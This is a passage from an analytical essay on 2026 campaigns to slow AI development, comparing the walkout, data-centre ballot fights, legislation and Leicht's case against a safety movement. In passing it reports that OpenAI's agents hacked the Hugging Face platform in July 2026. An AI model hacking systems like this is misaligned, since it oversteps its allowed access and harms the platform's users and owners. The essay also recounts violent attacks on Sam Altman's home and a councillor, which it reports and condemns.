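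Irreplaceable doesn't name its donors. It seems to have far more money than PauseAI, since its executive director's advertised salary of $250,000 to $300,000 is more than PauseAI's average yearly budget. It also offered campus organisers $2,000 a week, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. Each organiser was to coordinate about a dozen campuses, so nine could cover the 100 colleges Irreplaceable hoped to reach, for $18,000 a week.

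Critics suspect that Irreplaceable's money comes from effective altruists. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, reports that Coefficient Giving has given the Center for AI Safety more than $12 million. That doesn't show that any of the money reached Irreplaceable, which also collects donations from the public. A sceptic quoted by Protos called the campaign astroturfing, meaning that it only pretends to be grassroots. Paid organisers are weak evidence for this, because most large movements employ some. The undisclosed donors are a better reason for suspicion, which Irreplaceable could address by publishing their names.

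### Who took part in the walkout?

The walkout on 20 October 2026 is the closest thing to a test of whether a broad movement will adopt the safety community's main demand. Irreplaceable asked for a freeze on AI development, and its partners included Women's March, National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement. It listed 18 partners at first and 22 later. At least three of the 22 came from the safety community: Stop the AI Race, Humans in Control, and Evitable, which the AI professor David Krueger founded to inform and organise the public about large-scale risks from AI.

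A list of partners doesn't show how much each one did. For example, Weigel (2026) reports in *The Green New Deal fades as climate activism evolves* that Sunrise had turned much of its attention from climate policy to opposing the Trump administration.

Researchers can start a campaign and then leave it to others, as happened with Humans in Control. Vael Gates, who had interviewed 97 AI researchers in 2022, founded it in January 2026. In August Gates handed it over to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org with much more experience of organising. Humans in Control says its mission is still to secure an international agreement that nobody will develop superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. It accepts donations from employees of frontier labs but not from their founders or top executives.

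Irreplaceable relied heavily on lab staff for testimony. Its web page for the walkout, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, put seven quotations before the organisers' own argument. Five were from current or former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic: the two chief executives, Coxon, and the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Leo Gao. The other two were from senators. The organisers opened their argument by citing the quotations as proof that the people building AI think it could kill everyone. Irreplaceable had launched 11 days before Coxon resigned, so it didn't need this testimony to exist, but it quickly made it central to its appeal.

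The page also compared the walkout to the nuclear freeze rally of 1982 and claimed that experts had called the freeze naive. Some had, but several eminent scientists had supported it. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026), an essay published a few weeks before the walkout, also looks to the nuclear freeze for lessons on restraining AI.

KQED reports that activists rallied across 50 American cities and campuses, with about two dozen people at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. There is no reliable national total, but turnout would have been about 1,200 if every site had matched San Francisco, or 5,000 if sites had averaged 100 people. Both figures are far below the nearly one million people at the 1982 rally, though that movement had been growing for more than two years and Irreplaceable was under two months old.

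Many of the sites were universities. At one point before the event, Irreplaceable listed 22 sites whose details it had yet to announce, in 12 states and Washington, D.C., and 19 of them were campuses. The Massachusetts AI Action Network, a local group, sponsored the Boston rally, and organisers expected students from seven institutions, including MIT and Harvard (Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026)).

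Local reporters recorded these concerns among participants and speakers.

| Place | Concerns |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | Unelected technology companies, water use by data centres |
| Golden, Colorado | Cheating, climate, jobs for computing graduates |
| Denver | Data centres |
| Tallahassee, Florida | Surveillance, AI in hiring |
| Boston | Jobs, privacy, safety, technology in schools |

Few of the participants quoted in news reports spoke about losing control of AI. At the Colorado School of Mines, the student who organised the walkout told Denver7 that classmates used AI for tests and homework without consequences. At Florida A&M University, a student told WTXL that an AI system had rejected job applicants without a recruiter's involvement. The president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association demanded "Schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House*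 (2026). These examples suggest that people joined because of harms they already knew about and accepted a demand that others had written with a larger danger in mind. However, reporters may have chosen people with a local story to tell, so a survey of participants would be better evidence.

In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable aims to recruit people through their anger over data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and children's safety. Its slogan promises "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and only the last is mainly about existential risk. Irreplaceable wants unions, churches, parents and climate groups to agree on a shared federal agenda in 2027. It would then press candidates in 2028, seek legislation in 2029 and have binding rules in force by 1 January 2030.

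This schedule is a sign of independence, because it follows American elections rather than researchers' forecasts. Humans in Control also aims for action by a new president in early 2029. Some forecasters expect AI to start improving itself very rapidly in 2027. If they are right, both organisations will win their main demand too late, unless the movement can get something from the present government first.

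### What have campaigns won with little help from researchers?

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House had passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, and the Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort to remove it, mainly to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy. Governors and attorneys general from both parties also objected to losing their power to regulate AI.

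Alignment researchers were not central to this campaign, although some AI safety groups lobbied against the moratorium and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly opposed it. Fewer senators disliked the moratorium than the margin suggests. Even Ted Cruz, its main supporter, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

The vote matters to alignment indirectly, because it left California free to pass a law in September 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A coalition that cared mostly about children, musicians and states' rights protected a law that safety researchers wanted. The win may not last, since industry and some politicians still want federal law to override state rules.

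The campaign against data centres has won more binding decisions than any other campaign described here. On 3 November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents mainly cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

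Opposition to data centres had grown quickly. Common Dreams' *Elevating Data Center Activism for the 2028 Election*, an article by a supporter of the movement, reports that activism disrupted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first four months of 2026. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted new very large data centres statewide. In an August 2025 poll of 4,000 Americans, 43% supported a data centre near their home. By the following spring, support had fallen to 21%.

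People didn't need researchers to tell them about their electricity bills, so the movement against data centres could identify the problem itself, as the residents of Woburn did with toxic waste. But its local demands do little for alignment. Rejecting a data centre gives a town no say over how a company trains or tests its models, and the company can build somewhere else. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, which might slow AI development. The shortage would also slow safety research that needs large models, and companies might cut that research first.

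### What would the Sanders and Casar bill do?

Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored bills that reflect both movements. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on data centres. Weigel sees the bill as part of a progressive backlash that retains some of the aims of the Green New Deal, an earlier climate programme.

In September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Their proposal is close to what MIRI and PauseAI have asked for. Irreplaceable dates Sanders's press release on the bill to 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, though a news report after the resignation still described the bill as a promise. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends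 in January 2027.

Casar's interest in AI risk came directly from researchers. Mowshowitz reports that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* convinced Casar that AI poses an existential risk, which prepared him to respond when OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July and when Coxon resigned. Sanders publicly agreed with Coxon. Mowshowitz shares many of Yudkowsky's views and has reason to welcome this account, but the account fits the text of the proposal. Voters who dislike data centres are unlikely to have come up with a ban on superintelligence by themselves.

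### What happens when lab staff campaign?

Some insiders now take political action themselves instead of waiting for campaigners to quote them. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking governments to develop ways to slow automated AI development. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* gives the number as over 1,100 researchers, perhaps because it used an earlier count or left out staff who weren't researchers.

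Most of the signatories probably don't work on safety. Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at four leading labs, and even if all of them had signed, more than 900 of the signatures would have come from other people. That count may be too low, and some signatories may work at other companies, but the gap is large. Concern about the pace of AI has clearly spread well beyond the labs' alignment teams.

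In their statement, the employees ask for government action because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. In September Amodei used almost the same words when he urged companies and governments to "pace the frontier". He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic to report incidents and track its safety practices, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same (WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026)). The employees' statement may have influenced both men, but so may the Hugging Face attack and the public reaction to Coxon's resignation, which came days earlier.

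Employees can also pressure their managers. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes one such case, based on internal messages. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was developing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already advancing too fast. Google DeepMind employees in London are trying to form a union, partly so that their technology is built in line with their values.

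Signing requires much less sacrifice than striking or resigning, though, and most signatories kept working on the systems they want to slow down. Many insiders are also reluctant to speak. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews about existential risk, mostly with former employees. Mowshowitz attributes the reluctance mainly to cultural pressure inside the labs, and sometimes to a lack of permission. Campaigns that rely on insiders' warnings therefore depend partly on what AI companies will tolerate.

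### How much do the campaigns still need researchers?

The campaigns differ most in who runs them and whose word they rely on.

| Campaign | People behind it | Main testimony | Demand | Support or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Entrepreneur, safety community | Researchers | Pause in training | Small protests |
| ControlAI | AI startup | Researchers | Action on extinction risk | British legislators' signatures |
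| MIRI | Researchers | Its own staff | International halt | Access to Congress |
| Stop the AI Race | Safety community | Researchers, lab chiefs | Pause in development | Marches in San Francisco |
| Team Human | Video makers, Center for AI Safety | Experts, lab staff | Global slowdown | Channels with 300 million subscriptions |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Unions, Christian and safety groups | Mixed | Humans in charge of AI | Broad endorsement |
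| National Walkout | Organisers from other movements, links to Center for AI Safety | Lab staff | Freeze on development | About 50 places |
| Senate vote, 2025 | State officials, child-safety groups, musicians | Mostly non-researchers | Keep state AI laws | Won 99 to 1 |
| Data-centre measures, 2026 | Local residents | Residents | Limits on construction | Won nearly every vote |

The campaigns that relied least on researchers won the clearest victories, but their demands were also easier to meet, so the pattern doesn't show that researchers make campaigns lose. The Senate only had to remove a clause from a bill, and a town can refuse a building permit, whereas a worldwide limit on superintelligence needs several governments to agree and monitor one another. The campaigns with the most ambitious demands are also very new.

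Funding is the hardest part of the comparison for outsiders to check. It matters because the industry spends heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political committee whose supporters include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised more than $100 million, according to Blavity. The rival Guardrails Alliance has raised about $5 million and hopes for at least $15 million more. If the field's existing donors fund most of the campaigns for a slowdown, a few people could end much of this activity by changing their minds, however many volunteers the campaigns have.

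Public opinion is less of a constraint than it was. Team Human cites a September 2026 poll in which 68% of voters supported a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. But voters can tell a pollster they agree without caring much about the issue. Even after concern jumped in September, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, according to figures from the pollster David Shor that Mowshowitz quotes. Experienced organisers can do more than researchers to turn this mild support into votes and meetings.

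Campaigns depend most on researchers when their demands concern AI systems that don't exist yet. If all alignment researchers stopped speaking publicly, residents would still fight data centres and teachers would still object to AI in schools, but the case for banning superintelligence would lose most of its evidence. Researchers also matter for the details of an agreement to stop training large models, such as how inspectors could check that a country had complied. Humans in Control acknowledges that organising alone can't produce such an agreement, and lists among its own risks that volunteers may campaign for policies that do nothing about loss of control.

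Irreplaceable's plan for 2027 will test how independent the movement is. When unions, churches and climate groups negotiate a common agenda, they could give up the demand for a slowdown in exchange for job protections or limits on data centres, which more of their members have asked for. If they keep the limit on dangerous AI without safety groups at the talks to defend it, the movement will have adopted the demand as its own.

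## Does a public movement help or hurt the case for AI safety policy?

The risk that a coalition will bargain away the demand for a slowdown is part of a broader case against building a popular movement at all. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank, made that case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He accepts that many people already worry about AI, but he expects safety organisations and their donors to do more harm than good by recruiting these people into a movement.

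### Why does Leicht oppose a movement?

A useful movement would have to keep revising its demands, because nobody yet knows which laws would make AI safe and the technology is still changing. In 2023, for example, campaigners might have united behind a limit on models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Leicht thinks such a limit would be unworkable today, partly because a model's abilities now depend more on computing done after initial training.

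A small group of experts can drop an outdated demand quickly, but people who joined a movement to fight for it may see the change as a betrayal. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits and show that their goal is the same. Nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction, so the leaders of an AI safety movement lack an agreed reason for changing their demands.

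Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. To become large, it would have to appeal to people who fear for their jobs, dislike technology companies or worry about the environment. Those concerns are easier to explain than loss of control over AI and have more supporters. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with a law that does little about dangerous AI.

Leicht also worries that sponsored support makes real support look manufactured. Politicians pay attention to 5,000 protesters because they may represent millions of other voters, but protesters are a much poorer guide to public opinion if a donor paid to assemble them. Leicht thinks the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 because senators believed the opposition to it was genuine. If safety groups had organised that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have used this to discredit it.

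Finally, protesters' mistakes could damage the experts' credibility. Most people know little about AI safety, so they would judge the field by its most visible members. Opponents could use a protester's reckless statement against researchers and policy groups, especially if the same donors fund all of them.

Leicht would prefer a variety of narrow groups, each speaking for its own constituency on an issue its members already care about. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Similar groups could represent artists on copyright or workers on automation. A mistake by an artists' group wouldn't discredit alignment researchers, and a group with one purpose is harder to take over.

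The narrow groups have little reason to ask for rules on losing control of AI unless safety donors fund them. But if donors do, opponents can call the groups manufactured too.

### Can experts win lasting laws by themselves?

Campaigners answer that experts have already tried working quietly, with gains that were easy to reverse. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* gives two examples. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required some transparency from AI developers, but President Trump rescinded it. The EU's 2024 AI Act included testing and transparency rules that safety advocates had supported, but lawmakers have since delayed and weakened key provisions. The UK's AI Security Institute has lasted better, and other countries have copied it.

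SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is the campaigners' favourite evidence that modest demands don't guarantee success. It covered only the largest and most expensive models. It would have required their developers to publish safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down. Several leading AI companies opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

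The veto looks less decisive given what followed. A year later, Newsom signed a weaker law on safety plans and incident reports, and in July 2026 Illinois adopted annual independent audits almost unanimously. Experts therefore won part of what they had asked for within two years. But many campaigners want to stop companies from building superintelligence, and neither law would do that.

Campaigners also argue that politicians respond to organised voters. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that get involved will shape the result. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* urges ordinary citizens to speak up, arguing that politicians particularly fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about.

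Research on American politics gives this argument only limited support. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) and found that wealthy people and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens and mass-membership groups had little or none. Campaigners can reply that money matters most when few voters are following an issue. The votes against data centres are consistent with that reply, though most were local ballots that citizens decided directly.

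McCoy thinks the safety community has made the wrong choice on the danger of a takeover. McCoy argues that its members need allies because they can't match the AI industry's money, and that people who fear for their jobs or their children will fight hardest. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants to approach the subject of extinction indirectly, by what he calls side roads. PauseAI's American branch lets people join for any reason but, as a safeguard, requires them to accept its proposed solution.

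Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, thinks the climate movement holds together despite many disagreements because its members share one goal, to slow and reverse warming. Critics of AI have no such shared goal. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, warned Transformer that an alliance could be full of passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem. He said the two sides disagree about the water use of data centres, for example.

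### Which messages make people act?

Social Change Lab tested this directly in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act.

| Harm | Score on the mobilisation index |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

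Extinction scored 14, the lowest of all the harms tested. The top score was exactly 100, which suggests that the index rates each harm relative to the most mobilising one, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a statement of intent, though signing takes much less effort than joining a campaign.

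The ranking may also change with the news. Participants expressed more anger about child safety in their comments during a week when Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, was in the headlines for creating sexualised images of people. The trial ended months before Coxon's resignation. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, outlined experiments in Britain and the United States, but nobody has yet published a comparable trial with a representative American sample.

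Another message test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), found a similar pattern. Among its 1,063 respondents, existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. Behaviour outside experiments seems to fit this pattern. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. But marching takes far more effort than signing a petition, so this comparison exaggerates the difference.

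Extinction messages can still change what people believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% afterwards called the risk a global priority. People who go to such a talk are already unusually interested, and nobody measured whether they acted on their views later.

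Warnings about AI catastrophe don't seem to distract people from present harms either. Neuroscience News reports three online experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more. An alliance could therefore talk about extinction without making its other members' causes seem less urgent.

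However, making AI a political issue may not mobilise people. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political accounts of AI's economic effects in several countries. The accounts changed people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less likely to take political action. This casts doubt on some campaigners' expectation that job losses will produce a mass movement, although Social Change Lab found jobs to be a fairly strong theme.

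Legislators and the public need different messages. ControlAI won the support of more than a hundred British legislators with only three full-time staff. It had to convince a small group who would listen to a detailed argument, whereas a mass movement has to give thousands of busy people a reason to turn up.

Events probably matter more than wording. In September 2026, the pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, according to figures quoted by Mowshowitz. By then, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job losses within ten years.

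### Do radical protesters help the moderates?

The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's most extreme members on support for its moderates. Radicals can help by drawing attention to the cause and making the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or hurt by discrediting everyone associated with it.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg report two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and a second group that was either moderate or radical. Participants supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, because the moderates then seemed less extreme. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

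Some AI campaigners hope that calls for a complete halt will make audits and safety tests look like a compromise. The experiments suggest that a radical demand alone won't do this, at least among people who read about two groups once. They don't rule out a slower change in what politicians consider possible.

A study of real protests found a small benefit. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), by Markus Ostarek, Rogers and others, used surveys of the same British adults before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%. The study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news, so something else could have caused part of the rise.

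Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports another trial, which measured how news about disruptive protests affected attitudes to the environment rather than to moderate groups. Researchers showed each of 100 articles about disruptive protests in Britain to about 26 people, then compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who hadn't read an article. The environment became a more important issue to the readers, and most of the other clear effects were also positive.

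Rogers also credits Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021, with making home insulation a prominent issue. The public disliked the blockades, and the group said it had failed, but moderate organisations then won policy changes. Energy prices rose steeply that winter, which gave politicians another reason to think about insulation.

Leicht knows this research but doubts that it applies to AI. He argues that moderates benefit only if the public can clearly distinguish them from the radicals, which is unlikely when both depend on the same donors. The experiments are consistent with this condition, since participants read about two separate groups, but no experiment tested the effect of shared funding.

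So far the radicals in AI have mostly used peaceful tactics. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in September 2025, living on vitamins and electrolytes. His strike and a similar one outside Google DeepMind attracted press coverage, but neither company responded. Nobody has measured whether the strikes changed support for moderate groups.

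### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reported that he was carrying a document listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and that he had written online about existential risk from AI.

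The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. Anyone can join the server, so the messages don't show that PauseAI directed or encouraged him. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Police soon arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, for shooting at Altman's house.

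Most prominent people in AI safety also condemned the violence, including some of Altman's harshest critics, according to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots*. Many Instagram commenters applauded it. Social media comments are a poor sample of public opinion, but they suggest that anger at AI companies extends well beyond people who have read about superintelligence. In Indiana that month, a councillor who had approved a data centre found 13 bullet holes in his home and a note against data centres on his doorstep.

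One interpretation of the attack is that a public movement makes violence more likely. An argument that AI will soon kill everyone might persuade an unstable person that violence is justified, and a larger audience will contain more such people. Transformer argues that political organising makes violence less likely because it gives frightened people something peaceful to do, and notes that climate campaigning grew enormously without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. There have been too few incidents to tell which effect is larger. Under either interpretation, campaigns have reason to ban violence, respond to threats and offer new members practical work.

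A campaigner's careless language can do damage even when no attack follows. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after a podcast clip emerged in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies down. The Center limited the harm by acting quickly, but Leicht had this kind of incident in mind.

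### What would a movement do to the research field?

Researchers need governments to trust them, and their opponents are already trying to undermine that trust. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes safety evaluators as partisans who only pretend to be neutral. It criticises METR, for example, because its chief executive once supported open borders and because it works with the RAND Corporation, which receives much of its money from the US government. These criticisms don't concern METR's measurements or any protest, so the field would probably face such attacks even if nobody had marched against AI.

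A movement also changes what governments ask researchers to do. After Coxon's resignation, lawmakers wanted quick answers about how much time was left. That gives researchers more influence, but also a reason to claim more certainty than they have. Groups such as METR would be wise to leave campaigning to others, because officials of both parties must be able to accept their test results.

The effect of a public movement on who applies to the field is unknown. It could bring in organisers, lawyers and engineers who had never heard of LessWrong, or it could make alignment look like a political cause and put off conservatives and cautious academics. Leicht complained in 2025 that MATS had begun to direct talented young people into movement-building. They might otherwise have done research, but research fellowships have more applicants than places, so the field probably loses little when a few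 choose to campaign.

Research has not yet lost much money to campaigns. PauseAI's total funding since 2023 is roughly 0.15% of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025, though newer campaigns such as Irreplaceable seem better funded. Research could also lose money if large donors stopped funding AI safety altogether to avoid political attacks, but there is no public sign of this so far.

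### Which of Leicht's predictions have come true?

Campaigns have changed their demands more easily than Leicht expected. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. By autumn 2026, campaigners wanted an international slowdown, a ban on superintelligence and the tracking of AI chips, and there had been no visible revolt among supporters. Most supporters seem attached to the general idea of slowing down, not to a technical limit. Leicht cites Brexit as a movement tied to one demand, but many Leave voters later regrouped behind Nigel Farage to demand less immigration. Their example also supports Leicht's deeper worry, because a movement can change its demands without improving them.

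Leicht's prediction that other causes would take over the movement is partly right. A bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would stop data-centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* points out that the bill never defines "safe" and has no plan for an international treaty. It calls safety concerns a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. *Press Play To Continue* (Leicht, 2026) calls a pause "bad policy and worse politics".

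The bill does include safety measures, though. A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to that essay, pointed out that the bill would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against existential risk. Sanders's later proposal with Casar adopted the safety community's demand for a ban on superintelligence. In *Seductive Salience* (Leicht, 2026), Leicht doubts that winning over a politician like Sanders is much of a victory. He has a point while neither bill has passed, but the demand stayed intact when populist politicians first took it up.

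The predicted accusation of manufactured support came in September. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of claims that people who warn about AI belong to a paid influence campaign. Several politicians and the White House took up the argument. Johnston found that industry insiders and political groups were themselves promoting these claims. Irreplaceable does not disclose its donors, which makes the accusation harder to answer. But Leicht had noticed in 2025, before any large movement existed, that officials were watching the field's funding.

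The accusation that a few left-leaning donors created the movement has not yet made politicians ignore the public. Both bills, the rush of lawmakers to meet Nate Soares and the votes against data centres came in a year when opponents were looking for hidden donors. One reason is that much of the anger is plainly real and comes from voters in both parties, which makes it hard to dismiss as the donors' creation. KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a split on the right between Trump's advisers, who mostly want faster AI development, and parts of his base who distrust the companies.

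The claim that protesters would ruin the experts' reputation has the least evidence. Politicians paid more attention to safety researchers in September than before the April attack, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. The April attack may have lost the field some support that nobody measured. A second attack, by someone with a real position in a campaign, could do much more harm, particularly if that campaign shared a donor with the researchers.
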